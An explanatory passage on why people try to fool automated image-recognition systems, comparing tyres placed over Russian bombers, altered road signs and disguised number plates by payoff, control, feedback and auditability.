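Russia didn't need strong evidence that covering bombers with old tyres would work before trying it. If a bomber is worth $100 million and covering it costs $1,000, the tyres would pay for themselves by preventing the loss of just one bomber in 100,000, so their use isn't evidence that they work. A pattern computed to fool a particular model might work better, but Russia would need to know which model the enemy used, and the pattern would have to keep working despite changes in height, angle and weather.

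On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers at several Russian air bases, and Ukraine's videos showed tyres on some of the aircraft. Ukraine's security service said that the operation combined human control with AI, which took over on a planned route when some drones lost their signal. The tyres didn't protect every plane, but a person steering a drone can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The attack therefore didn't test whether the tyres would confuse an automated system, and no public measurement from 2025 or 2026 shows whether they would.

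### How the three cases compare

| | Road signs | Number plates | Military aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Harm to others, but no obvious income | Avoiding tolls, fines or tracking | Protecting very expensive equipment |
| Control over the object | Anyone can reach the sign | The driver controls the plate | The military controls the whole aircraft |
| Feedback | Possible by testing the same car model | Toll bills, but little from police cameras | Very little about the enemy's model |
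| Auditability | The altered sign remains, but the culprit may be unknown | The plate and car can lead police to the driver | The enemy can see the tyres but can't prosecute anyone |

Whether people try to fool these systems depends on their incentives as well as their access. Researchers have tested road-sign attacks on real cars, and an attacker could do the same but has little to gain. A military force gets almost no feedback on its enemy's models, but it can justify a cheap disguise that may never work. Drivers are an intermediate case because they have a reason to fool number-plate readers but risk a criminal record for a fairly small benefit.
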